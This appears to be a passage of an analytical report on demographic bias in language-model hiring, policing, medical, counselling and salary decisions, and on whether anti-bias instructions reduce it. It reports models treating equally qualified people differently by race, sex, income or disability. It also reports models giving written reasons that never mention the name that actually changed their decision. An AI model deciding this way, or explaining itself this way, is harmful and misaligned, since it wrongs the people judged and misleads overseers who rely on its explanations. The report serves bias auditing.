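This supports only part of Gao and colleagues' explanation. Post-training strengthened the preference for Black candidates, but models without post-training already leaned slightly towards Black candidates, not White ones. That lean is weak evidence about the original training text, since these models barely responded to qualifications either. Post-training also made the weight of each qualification roughly three to five times as large. Much of the demographic change could therefore come from models becoming more responsive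 to everything in a CV, rather than from learning anything specific about race or sex.

Wang and colleagues attribute the different result for disability to the training data. They examined the safety examples used to post-train Olmo 3, a model family whose training data is public, and found that examples advocating a group's equal standing covered disability 40 per cent less often than race. The imbalance fits their explanation, but a correlation in one model family cannot establish the cause.

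Results also depend on how a test reveals race. In *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), GPT-3.5 favoured women and African Americans when the prompt stated gender and race outright. The tasks differed from those in the hiring audit, so the two are only loosely comparable, but the result shows that an older model did not always favour White people or men. Post-training probably accounts for much of today's preference for Black and female candidates. The evidence that models before 2024 generally favoured White applicants is much weaker.

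### Police calls without clear signs of threat

A call to the police may give a model much less information than a CV does. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 15 scenarios, each written in two versions. Each model classified every version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, for a total of 19,800 classifications. The models assigned each call one of five priority levels, from no police response to an immediate specialised one.

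For religion and race, only one version contained a cue, such as a hijab or the words "Black man". For sex, one version featured a woman and the other a man. The prompt included an instruction to judge only the incident, which is already a mild safeguard, though it names no demographic group.

In six scenarios, all describing violence in progress, the demographic detail shifted the priority by an average of 0.015 levels. In the other nine, which include a man loitering near a monument, the average shift was 0.207 levels. All 34 shifts of half a level or more came from these nine.

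Guey and colleagues appear to have sorted the scenarios after seeing the results, which makes their significance test for the difference circular. The averages also ignore direction, so chance variation inflates them. The models put almost every violent call at the second-highest level, which left little variation for a demographic detail to explain. Even so, the six scenarios with almost no gap are the ones that describe violence in progress, and chance alone would rarely produce that pattern.

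No single stereotype explains the direction of the gaps. When a man left a bag at a subway station, a cue that he was Muslim raised the priority by 0.385 levels in English, but a similar cue lowered it by 0.233 levels for a man loitering near a monument, mainly because of a few models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the loitering case by 1.67 levels in English and 2 in Mandarin.

In English, the models gave a call a priority 0.220 levels lower when the caller reported being followed home by "a Black man" than when the caller mentioned no race. This might spare the suspect a police response, but it also gives the caller less urgent help. The experiment does not show how the models would have treated a White suspect.

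The size of the gaps depended on the language and the model, so a police force that tested one model in one language would learn little about other models or languages. The average shift by sex was 0.154 levels in Mandarin and 0.079 in English, while the shift by race was 0.055 in Mandarin and 0.109 in English. Across all scenarios, the average shift ranged from 0.033 levels for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.269 for DeepSeek V3.2.

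### Does more information shrink the gap?

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of ambiguity because it deliberately varied the amount of information. Six models gave 243,000 multiple-choice answers about fictional students, each scored from 1 to 4. Adding a demographic label changed the score by an average of 0.19 points when descriptions were vague, and by 0.07 when they included concrete details such as grades and attendance.

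The gaps by income were largest when the models had little other information. In graduation planning, low-income students scored 0.59 points below a student with no label, and affluent students scored 0.39 above.

Income also affected medical recommendations. Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that the models recommended advanced tests such as CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients with the same clinical details. Some models also recommended mental health evaluations based on demographics rather than medical need.

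*Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026), a later study with two of the same researchers, tested the effect of ambiguity more closely. It collected 2.04 million answers from twelve models about 100 invented patients. The largest gaps were in referrals to mental health services when the diagnosis was unclear, and they shrank when the case contained clearer diagnostic information.

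*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* (2026) applied Omar and colleagues' test to OpenEvidence, a tool that bases its answers on medical literature. The tool was consistent on triage, diagnostic tests and treatment, where codified rules guide the decision. But it recommended mental health screening in 78 to 87 per cent of responses about homeless patients, compared with 9 per cent of those about patients with no demographic label.

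These medical studies are more consistent about where gaps appear than about their direction. In the dizziness cases, homeless patients were 7.7 percentage points less likely than unlabelled patients to get a mental health referral. Low-income patients were 4 percentage points more likely to get a brain scan, although Omar and colleagues had found that they got less testing. A firm therefore cannot infer the direction of a gap in one medical task from its direction in another.

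More information about a student does not always narrow the gap, and can even reverse it. In the counselling test, DeepSeek Reasoner still scored labelled students 0.29 points higher than unlabelled ones when it had average grades and attendance figures, while the other models' gaps fell close to zero. The models were 0.25 points more inclined to attribute problems to a lack of effort for an immigrant student than for an unlabelled one when given vague praise, but 0.30 points less inclined when given average grades and attendance.

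Wang and colleagues found that post-training introduced an extra penalty for women, Black candidates and disabled candidates when a CV listed no work experience. A model that favours women on average may therefore treat a female school-leaver with no work experience less favourably than that average suggests.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, November 2026) audited four open-weight models as hiring systems, using CVs for Indian jobs. It found sharp differences between individuals, but on average neither scores nor shortlisting differed significantly by caste, based on a comparison of surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have constitutional protection in India, with other surnames.

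When a software engineer's CV lacked two required qualifications, GPT-OSS-120B scored it 55 out of 100 under the name "Pooja Nadar", which is in the protected set, and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". Both names scored 85 with the complete CV. For a legal job, Nemotron-3-Ultra favoured the name from the protected set, scoring "Sneha Yadav" 78 and "Sneha Jha" 55. Roy and colleagues found these examples after the main analysis, and with 80 names per CV, some extreme pairs will arise by chance.

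The same researchers also used US name data to test names associated with five racial and ethnic groups. Three models showed no significant differences, while Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29 in comparisons of groups by ethnicity and sex. The researchers caution that finding no significant differences does not mean the other models are neutral.

Despite the exceptions, ambiguous cases are a good place for a deployer to look for gaps. The logistics firm should include borderline applicants in its paired test, because almost any model could look fair if every CV were obviously strong or obviously unsuitable.

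### Why a reversed gap matters

An anti-bias instruction that shifted every model's decisions by two points towards Black applicants would cut GPT-3.5-turbo's gap against them from 2.12 points to 0.12, but widen GLM-5.1's gap in their favour from 1.60 points to 3.60. An instruction that made the models ignore race would reduce both gaps, so the firm needs to find out which effect its wording has.

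In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, some models, such as LLaMA 13B, were up to three times as likely to hire women as men under one of the prompts meant to reduce bias. The prompt did not produce equal treatment, but this figure alone does not show how much of the preference the prompt caused.

People disagree about whether a reversed gap is a problem. Gao and colleagues argue that a screening tool that favours either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. On this view, a White applicant rejected by GLM-5.1 because of his name has the same complaint as a Black applicant rejected by GPT-3.5-turbo because of hers.

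The other view takes into account the disadvantages people face elsewhere. Adamczyk and colleagues raise the possibility, without endorsing it, that favouring historically underserved groups is a "beneficial overcorrection". In hiring, the argument would rest on discrimination by human employers, who gave equally qualified Black candidates 32 per cent fewer positive responses in the research that Wang and colleagues use as a benchmark. If a model passes a few more Black applicants to recruiters who then favour White ones, the final result could be more equal than with a neutral model.

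This argument is weaker when the model does not favour the group that employers disadvantage. In the same benchmark, employers already favoured women by 4 per cent, and models raised that advantage to 13 per cent. Disabled candidates received 41 per cent fewer positive responses from employers, and the models on average penalised them too, though much less. The size of any offset also depends on which model a firm uses. If it replaced Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3.3-70B, a three-point advantage for Black applicants would almost disappear, even if the recruiters' behaviour stayed the same.

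Every post-trained model in Wang and colleagues' study favoured women, and they are concerned that a man could face the same small disadvantage at every firm that screens with one of them. Human discrimination is concentrated in a minority of employers, so an applicant can often escape it by applying elsewhere.

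## Does an instruction not to discriminate reduce the gap?

An instruction not to discriminate usually narrows the gap but rarely closes it. In a few recent models it has widened the gap, and some small models respond by accepting or rejecting everyone.

### The wordings that worked on Claude 2.0

Much of the later research builds on an experiment that Anthropic published in December 2023. For *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used a language model to draft 96 yes-or-no questions, each about a single person, and kept 70. The questions covered decisions such as whether to make a job offer or grant parole, and "yes" was always the better answer for the person. The researchers filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, then put the resulting 9,450 prompts to Claude 2.0,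 an Anthropic model of that year.

They recorded the probability p that the model gave to "yes" and converted it into log-odds:

log-odds = ln[ p / (1 − p) ]

A group's discrimination score is the average difference between its log-odds of a "yes" answer and those of a 60-year-old white man with the same description. A score of zero means the model treats the two alike on average. A score of +1.0 corresponds to a rise from a 50 per cent chance of "yes" to 73 per cent, but from 95 per cent to only 98 per cent. The scale suits questions to which the model is already very likely to answer "yes", because the gap in percentage points would look small even if the demographic detail had a strong influence.

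Without any instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-binary people over men, and every other racial group over white people. It was less favourable to people over 60. The racial effects were smaller when names were the only sign of race. To close the race and gender gaps, an instruction therefore had to remove an advantage for groups that have historically faced discrimination.

Tamkin and colleagues added various passages to the end of the prompts. In the simplest, they told the model it was important that demographic characteristics "do not influence this decision", repeating "really" one, two or four times before "important". In another, they ruled out affirmative action. The "illegal to discriminate" passage prohibited discrimination for or against disadvantaged groups and mentioned "negative legal ramifications". In the "ignore demographics" passage, they told the model that personal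 details were present because of "a technical quirk in our system" and asked it to decide as if it had seen a version without them.

The "illegal" and "ignore" passages each lowered the average score to about 0.15, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 54 per cent. A passage combining the two also brought the score close to zero, while some of the others lowered it less.

Tamkin and colleagues checked whether the passages had simply made the model answer everyone alike by comparing its decisions with and without each one. For the two best passages the correlation was about 92 per cent, so strong cases mostly stayed strong and weak cases mostly stayed weak. The model could still have approved fewer or more people overall, because a shift that affects every case equally does not change the correlation. If an instruction lowered all the log-odds by 2, for example, the correlation would be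 perfect, but a person with an even chance of approval would now have a 12 per cent chance.

The style of the question mattered about as much as the choice of instruction. Emotional language increased the scores and a formal bulleted list reduced them, although neither mentioned fairness. The descriptions were only a paragraph long, so the results may not apply to a realistic hiring prompt or a mortgage application.

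High scores can also be misleading. *Compared to What?* (2026) put the same scenarios to two newer models. The larger model had a raw score of +1.00 for Black people, but the paper's tests could not distinguish the demographic effects from its baseline.

### When the gap closes because everyone fails

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) tried similar instructions on two much smaller models and got very different results. The models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B (about two and three billion parameters), made university admission and hiring decisions about invented applicants. Each profile listed a few qualifications, such as grades or years of experience, and a name that suggested the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or White.

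The researchers measured unequal treatment with what they call BiasScore. For each profile, they count an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0, then take the standard deviation σ of the four decisions:

BiasScore = 100 × (σ_1 + σ_2 + … + σ_N) / N

where N is the number of profiles. A profile adds nothing if all four names receive the same decision. It counts as 43.3 if one name receives a different decision from the other three, and as 50 if the names split two against two. BiasScore therefore resembles a flip rate, because it ignores which group benefits. Gemma's starting score of 13.54 in admissions means that the decision depended on the name for between 27 and 31 per cent of profiles.

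The table shows how Gemma's scores and acceptance rates changed with each instruction.

| Instruction to Gemma | BiasScore, admissions | Accepted | BiasScore, hiring | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | 55.4% | 8.55 | 64.4% |
| Do not discriminate | 19.60 | 30.2% | 20.34 | 44.1% |
| Do not discriminate, it is illegal and unethical | 23.07 | 42.0% | 20.63 | 28.4% |
| Very important that demographics have no influence | 5.49 | 3.8% | 0.00 | 0% |
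| No affirmative action | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 | 0% |

The plain instruction and the one that mentioned the law both widened the gap. The instruction against affirmative action produced a perfect score in both tasks, but only because Gemma rejected every applicant.

Even the apparent improvement to 5.49 is misleading. A model that accepts only 3.8 per cent of applicants cannot have a BiasScore above about 6.5, because it has so few acceptances to distribute unequally, and 5.49 is close to that ceiling. At that score, more than 60 per cent of the remaining acceptances must have gone to an applicant whose three identically qualified counterparts were all unsuccessful.

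LLaMA erred in the opposite direction, accepting nearly everyone when told "Do not discriminate". The instruction cut its BiasScore from 14.20 to 0.87 in admissions and from 26.79 to 1.79 in hiring, but it also raised the acceptance rate by 47 points in admissions and 30 points in hiring. A test that reported only the BiasScore would have shown a large improvement and not the rise in acceptances.

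A total collapse is easy to notice, but the logistics firm might miss a smaller shift. Suppose its tool invites 30 per cent of applicants with names like Emily's and 26 per cent of those with names like Fatima's. After the firm adds an instruction, the figures fall to 6 and 5.2 per cent. The gap has shrunk from 4 percentage points to 0.8, but Fatima's chance of an invitation is still about 87 per cent of Emily's, the same as before.

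A change in the acceptance rate can also make bias look worse than it is. A stricter model has a different set of borderline applicants. If that set is larger than before, names will change more decisions even if their influence on the model hasn't grown. This could explain some of Gemma's increase.

The experiment also does not show that the fairness message caused the collapse, because Nguyen and Tan did not compare their instructions with neutral sentences of the same length. They describe both models as very sensitive to prompt format. Gemma's admissions prompt already included the instruction to "be very selective" and an acceptance rate of 1 per cent, so almost any further warning might have made it reject everyone.

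The researchers also chose starting prompts that produced racial differences, because they wanted a bias to study. The starting scores are therefore weak evidence of how biased these models usually are. But this choice makes the cases where the instruction backfired more convincing, because a score selected for being high would normally tend to fall when the wording changes.

Nguyen and Tan had more success editing the part of Gemma's internal calculation that represented race. This reduced BiasScore to 5.75 in admissions and 5.31 in hiring, and changed acceptance only slightly. But the method requires access to the model's weights, and it stopped working when they presented the same profiles as a bulleted list.

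### Can a model ignore what it has read?

The "ignore demographics" passage assumes that a model can work out what it would have decided without the demographic details. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested that assumption on GPT-4.1 and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They adapted 65 scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues and wrote eight versions of each, covering two sexes and four racial groups. They also wrote a blind version that mentioned neither race nor sex, to show what each model actually decided without that information.

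The instructions partly reduced the differences between groups, but both models still favoured Black people under all three wordings, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly under two of them. The models' answers also moved further from their blind answers, measured by average distance in log-odds.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
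| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you did not know | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The most direct instruction to give the blind answer moved the models furthest from it. This would have changed real decisions, because the instruction made "yes" much more likely in cases where the blind answer had been "no". Large distances in log-odds do not always matter, however, since a move from 5 to 9 only raises the chance of "yes" from 99.3 to 99.99 per cent.

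In one scholarship scenario, the same instruction reversed GPT-4.1's preference, from favouring men by 0.67 in log-odds to favouring women by 1.95. An average across all 65 scenarios can hide such reversals.

Christian and Mazor therefore checked for a different kind of distortion than Tamkin and colleagues did. A high correlation with the original decisions is reassuring if those decisions were sound apart from the bias. The distance from the blind answer shows whether the demographic details still affect the model's answer. A firm could measure both, since it can remove the names from a sample of CVs and run them through its tool again.

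### One added sentence in nine models

A larger study, of financial advice in India, shows how much the effect varies among recent models. For *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) wrote 39,150 prompts in which a technology worker or graduate asks for a number: the starting salary or pay rise to expect, the counter-offer to make, or the amount to charge for freelance work. The prompts used 87 descriptions of caste, religion, region, gender, disability and type of settlement. Half the prompts were in English and half in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English common online in India.

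For any two prompts that differed only in a demographic detail, the researchers compared the model's answers a and b:

pair difference = |a − b| / [ (a + b) / 2 ] × 100

The average gap was 20.2 per cent, roughly the difference between advising one graduate to expect 1,000,000 rupees a year and an equally qualified one to expect 1,225,000.

Nair and colleagues then repeated the starting-salary questions and added one sentence to the system prompt: "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased." The last two columns of the table show what happened to the pair differences for these questions. The other columns cover all the questions.

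| Model | Pair difference, English | Pair difference, Hinglish | Consistency of group ranking, English | Effect of the sentence, English | Effect of the sentence, Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.3% | 7.9% | 0.27 | Smaller | Smaller |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.3% | 9.3% | 0.27 | Smaller | Smaller |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.5% | 11.3% | 0.27 | Smaller | Smaller |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.7% | 15.2% | 0.21 | Smaller | Smaller |
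| GLM 5.1 | 16.5% | 20.4% | 0.19 | Larger | Larger |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | 19.0% | 0.21 | Smaller | Smaller |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30.0% | 26.9% | 0.18 | Smaller | Smaller |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.7% | 38.7% | 0.11 | Almost unchanged | Smaller |
| Sarvam 105B | 39.8% | 36.0% | 0.12 | Smaller | Smaller |

Sarvam 105B, an Indian model, improved the most. Its average difference on English salary questions fell by a quarter, from 46.8 to 34.9 per cent. That still leaves a typical pair about as far apart as 1,000,000 and 1,420,000 rupees. Gemini 3 Flash improved only modestly in English, but it had little room to improve. GLM 5.1 got worse in both languages.

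The pair difference has no direction, so both systematic bias and erratic answers can increase it. The consistency column helps to separate the two by showing Kendall's W, which is 1 if a model always ranks the groups in the same order and close to 0 if the order keeps changing. DeepSeek V3.2 and Sarvam 105B had large differences but little consistency. Rephrasing a question could change their rankings of the groups almost completely. Sarvam's improvement may therefore reflect steadier answers as much as fairer ones.

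Some differences had a clear direction. Several models gave higher figures to people with no disability than to people with an intellectual disability. Models also often recommended charging customers from large cities more than those from villages. Nair and colleagues do not report whether the added sentence reduced these gaps.

Their test also lacks an equivalent of the acceptance rate, so it does not show whether the added sentence raised or lowered everybody's salary estimate, or led a model to give similar figures to strong and weak graduates. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers measured how strongly each model's answers responded to qualifications, but they did not report this for the prompts with the fairness sentence.

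### Dutch decisions and job recommendations

Longer instructions may do better than a single sentence. In *Discrimination by LLMs*, researchers working with the Dutch employment agency translated the scenarios of Tamkin and colleagues into Dutch and tested five instructions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, using 151,200 prompts in English and Dutch. Some instructions set out rules of equality, one described the harm a wrong decision could do, and others told the model it was an expert in unbiased decisions.

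The most reliable instruction, which combined the rules, the expert role and a list of steps, reduced the gap between the most and least favoured groups by about 27 per cent on average. In English, all five instructions reduced GPT-4o's gaps, but not all of them reduced GPT-3.5's. Random variation between runs can't explain the result, because repeated prompts produced almost identical probabilities.

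The instructions reduced gaps by an average of 14.6 per cent when the prompt stated a person's background and gender, but by 8.9 per cent when it gave only a name. The second figure is more relevant to the logistics firm, because a CV seldom states the applicant's race.

Recommendations are harder to judge than yes-or-no decisions, because two people can receive different lists without either list being clearly better. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) asked three models with seven to nine billion parameters to suggest jobs or news stories based on a person's history. They compared the list for "this user" with the list for "her", "him" or "them", or for someone such as "a senior citizen", and measured how much the overlap between the two lists varied across groups.

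The best instruction reduced the unevenness by age in LLaMA 3.1 8B's job recommendations by 74 per cent, from 0.208 to 0.054. But all three instructions made Gemma 2 9B's job recommendations less even by gender, raising the unevenness score from 0.026 to between 0.071 and 0.080. The instructions did little harm to the recommendations' relevance in most cases, but one reduced LLaMA's relevance score for jobs from 0.42 to 0.34.

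As with BiasScore, a low number can be misleading. News recommendations appeared almost perfectly even by age because mentioning any age group changed the list almost completely. Every group's overlap with the neutral list was close to zero, so the overlap hardly varied between groups.

An instruction can also draw a model's attention to the characteristic it is supposed to ignore. When Rotar and colleagues told the models to avoid gender bias and referred to the reader as "her", the models recommended many more stories about women's sport and achievements. The lists for "him" and "them" stayed largely the same.

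### Why do the results disagree?

Researchers have tested model size most directly. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) gave anti-bias instructions to Anthropic models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. The instructions began to work at about 22 billion. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) put the threshold at 3.8 billion, and a model with one billion parameters got worse. Both studies relied mainly on tests of stereotypes, such as whether a model assumes that a grandfather rather than his grandson struggled with a phone.

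Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B fall below both thresholds, so size could explain why they failed, but not why the far larger GLM 5.1 did. Large models can also fail to follow complicated instructions. When one method in *Bias after Prompting* (2025) told models to reflect on their answers, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 tried to rewrite every sentence instead of answering the question. None of the instructions in that study consistently stopped models' existing biases from carrying over.

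The effect of an instruction not to discriminate also depends on post-training. Ganguli and colleagues asked their largest model whether to admit students to a law course. Without the instruction, the model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student than an equally qualified white one. With the instruction and a request to reason first, it was 7 points more likely to admit the Black student. With the instruction alone, the gap closed after about 600 steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback, then reopened in favour of Black students with further training.

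The instruction thus moved the model's decisions in one direction instead of making the model disregard race. The more training strengthens this response, the further the same instruction may move a model's decisions.

The evidence on wording is less conclusive. Specific instructions worked better than vague ones in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, and the longest instruction did best in the Dutch study. An appeal to the law was among the best instructions on Claude 2.0 and the worst on Gemma in both tasks, but the wording differed. The Claude version ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups as well as discriminating against them, while Gemma's was a single sentence calling discrimination illegal and unethical. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the model.

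*DeFrame* (2026) found that models often look unbiased when a question frames a comparison one way and biased when it is framed another way. Existing debiasing prompts reduced bias overall but did not make the models behave consistently across framings. Most of the tests used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so larger models may be more consistent.

Another possible explanation is the size of the gap before anyone adds an instruction. In Rotar and colleagues' study of job recommendations, the differences by age were already large and narrowed in eight of the nine combinations of model and instruction. The differences by gender were much smaller and widened in seven of the nine. The researchers did not set out to test this explanation, and age and gender may differ in other ways. Chance also tends to make unusually large measurements shrink and unusually small ones grow when repeated.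 But if the pattern holds more widely, an instruction will help most where the firm has already found a large gap and be most likely to backfire where it has found almost none.

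## Does the instruction still work in a realistic prompt, and what works where it fails?

An anti-bias instruction can seem to work in a short test prompt but still leave a large gap in a prompt like those a company would use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested seven models with an anti-bias instruction in every prompt. Average racial gaps were 2 points or less in simple prompts but reached almost 12 points when the researchers added details about the employer. Editing the models' internal calculations brought the average gaps below 2.5 points, but this requires access to the models' weights.

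### What happened when the prompt named an employer

Karvonen and Marks used about 120 real CVs of people in information technology. They changed the names and pronouns so that each applicant appeared to be a Black or White man or woman. They told the model that it was a candidate screening agent, gave it one of four anti-bias instructions, and asked it to answer only "Yes" or "No" on whether to interview the applicant.

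The simple prompts followed the design of earlier studies. In the realistic prompts, the researchers described the job as a mid-level IT role at Meta, named three locations, and pasted in the description of Meta's culture from its careers site. The table shows each model's racial gap in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions, and which group the model favoured.

| Model | Gap, simple prompt | Approved | Gap, Meta text | Approved |
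|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Black 1.1 | 84% | Black 8.9 | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Black 0.5 | 80% | Black 8.4 | 49% |
| GPT-4o | Black 1.1 | 75% | Black 6.6 | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | Black 1.9 | 87% | Black 11.6 | 40% |
| Gemma-3 12B | White 0.7 | 86% | Black 10.3 | 53% |
| Gemma-3 27B | Black 0.5 | 93% | Black 3.8 | 83% |
| Gemma-2 27B | Black 0.5 | 95% | Black 2.1 | 80% |

The gaps by sex favoured women and were mostly smaller. The exception was GPT-4o, which already favoured women by 3.8 points in the simple prompts, and by 6.8 points under one of the instructions. The claim that instructions work in simple settings therefore holds better for race than for sex.

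Meta's text praised varied backgrounds and "different voices", which might have nudged the models towards Black and female applicants. To check this, Karvonen and Marks deleted the section on accessibility and engagement and ran the three commercial models again. Gaps of similar size remained, which is evidence against this explanation. The models also favoured Black and female applicants for jobs at General Motors and at Palantir in Texas, but those results don't test the explanation because those companies' texts also mention inclusion and a wide range of backgrounds.

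The realistic prompts described the employer at length but, unlike most real ones, gave no detailed job description, so the models had little to compare a CV with. Gaps tend to be larger when a case contains little relevant information, so a full list of requirements might have narrowed the gaps in these tests.

### The demand for the top 10 per cent

The researchers next asked the commercial models to give one or two sentences of reasoning before the verdict. With the Meta text still in place, Gemini's racial gap almost disappeared, and GPT-4o's fell from 6.6 points to just under 4.

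They then added another passage to the prompt, saying that the company could interview only 10 of more than 200 applicants and that the model should accept only those in roughly the top 10 per cent. Gemini's gap returned to about 7 points. GPT-4o's rose only to 4.6 points, but because the model now approved far fewer people, the relative gap grew sharply. It had approved Black applicants 5 per cent more often than White ones before the change, and approved them 26 per cent more often afterwards.

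Claude Sonnet 4 rejected almost everyone under the new demand, so the researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the reasoning tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap rose from 2.4 to 7.8 points when they added the demand. The comparison is harder to interpret for Claude because the difference between the two models' results could come from the model as well as the format.

Most models did not apply the 10 per cent limit literally. When Karvonen and Marks combined a similar demand with General Motors' text, Mistral Small still approved about two thirds of applicants. It favoured Black applicants by 5.7 points, half the gap it showed with the Meta text alone. A stricter-sounding prompt therefore does not always produce a larger gap, and a deployer cannot predict how an added passage will affect one prompt from its effect in another.

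Karvonen and Marks also checked whether the models' written reasons revealed the bias. They searched for keywords and had GPT-4o review the text, and found no case in which a model cited race or sex. They then tested Claude Sonnet 4 in reasoning mode with a milder limit of 20 interviews, and it approved 39 per cent of applicants. It favoured Black and female applicants by 10 to 11 points. The decision changed with the name for 63 CVs, and the reasoning did not mention a demographic detail for any of them.

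In one of those pairs, the model approved "Tamika Williams" for 20 years' experience, an engineering degree and a record of leadership. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, for an outdated format and too little experience of modern technology companies. A recruiter who read only Todd's rejection would find nothing wrong with it. Some of the 63 changes may be noise, and an accurate explanation would not attribute those to race, but noise alone does not produce a 10-point gap in one direction.

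### How much did the wording matter?

The four instructions ranged from two sentences to several paragraphs. The first was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. The second was a version of the strong warning from Tamkin and colleagues' experiment, which forbids both discriminating against disadvantaged groups and favouring them. The third was a request to check for hidden assumptions, and the fourth set out principles of equal opportunity. The table shows the racial gap under each instruction with the Meta text and a yes-or-no answer. Every gap favours Black applicants.

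| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Mistral Small | Average of all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reminder | 11.3 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 14.4 | 7.7 |
| Strong warning | 7.1 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Hidden assumptions | 7.5 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 14.9 | 7.0 |
| Equal opportunity | 9.6 | 11.3 | 8.3 | 13.0 | 8.5 |

No wording was best everywhere. With the legal reminder, GPT-4o had its smallest gap and Claude had its largest. The longest instruction had the largest average gap, although it warned that a model might favour one group "even with good intentions" and rejected favouritism in either direction.

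Many of these differences could be chance, since each figure rests on roughly 220 to 240 pairs. Assuming the runs are independent, the 4.2-point difference between Claude's best and worst instructions has a standard error of at least 2.6 points, which is too large to separate the two. The drop in Mistral's gap to 4.1 points under the strong warning is probably real, because the other three instructions left gaps of at least 13 points. The same warning had no comparable effect on Gemini.

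The averages over four instructions are also less certain than the paper's error bars suggest. Karvonen and Marks combined the four standard errors as

SE_avg = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + SE₃² + SE₄²) / 4

which assumes four independent samples. All four instructions used the same CVs, so a CV that happened to suit Black names under one instruction would often do so under the others. If the four results moved together perfectly, the true standard error would be twice as large. Even then, the largest gaps would be hard to explain as noise, especially as they recur across models.

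### Did the instructions fail?

The gaps were large despite the instructions, but the experiment can't show whether the instructions reduced them, because every condition in the paper included one, even in the raw results in the appendices. Without an instruction, Mistral's gap with the Meta text might have been 20 points, which would mean the instructions removed almost half of it, or 5 points, which would mean they widened it.

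The instructions could plausibly widen the gaps, because the gaps already favoured the groups that such instructions usually aim to protect. The hidden-assumptions wording, for example, told the model to consider whether a missing requirement might unfairly exclude protected groups. A model could respond by being more lenient towards applicants with Black names. In Ganguli and colleagues' test of law-course admissions, an instruction not to discriminate led a heavily trained model to favour Black students.

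One comparison weakly supports this. When Gao and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash real job advertisements and no anti-bias instruction, it favoured Black applicants by only 0.37 points. With Meta's text and an instruction, the gap was 8.4 points. The applicants, jobs and prompts all differed, so the comparison does not establish that the instruction widened the gap, but it does show that realistic text does not always produce a large one.

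*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* compared a plain prompt with two alternatives, one that added a statement in support of diversity and one that asked the model to explain itself. Neither consistently produced less bias than the plain prompt. They did best on suggested pay, where the models favoured men, as one would expect if such prompts mainly push results towards women.

The simple prompts may also have hidden an existing preference. With those prompts the models approved between 75 and 95 per cent of applicants, so few cases were close enough for a name to change the outcome. The same shift in log-odds changes a 95 per cent chance of approval by far fewer percentage points than a 50 per cent chance. The Meta text lowered approval rates in all seven models. Mistral's rate fell most, by 47 points, and its gap was then the largest. Gemini's gap vanished when it gave reasons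 and its approval rate rose to 87 per cent, but returned when the top-10-per-cent demand cut the rate to 47 per cent.

This accounts for only part of the increase. Mistral's gap grew sixfold in percentage points, but it also grew nearly threefold in log-odds, from about 0.17 to 0.49, calculated from the average approval rates. The company text seems to have strengthened the effect of the name as well as turning more applicants into borderline cases.

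The logistics firm should test the complete prompt, including any text about the company, at its real approval rate. A test in which nearly everyone gets an interview can show little bias, so passing it is weak evidence that the instruction works.

### Do later tests find the same gaps?

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a replication. It reused Karvonen and Marks's CV data with seven models that reasoned before deciding, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Another language model proposed features that might influence the decision and, for each one, wrote two versions of each CV that differed in that feature. The researchers looked for features that changed decisions significantly but that the reasoning mentioned as a factor in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

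Five of the seven models favoured women in this way, and five favoured applicants with Black names or other signs of being Black. The effects were about 3 to 5 points. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, favoured Black-sounding names by 3.7 points, with an interval of 1.9 to 5.4. Arcuschin and colleagues say these effects are smaller than the earlier gaps because of the written reasoning. They call their figures lower bounds because their strict tests miss small effects, but selecting only the significant results tends to exaggerate their size.

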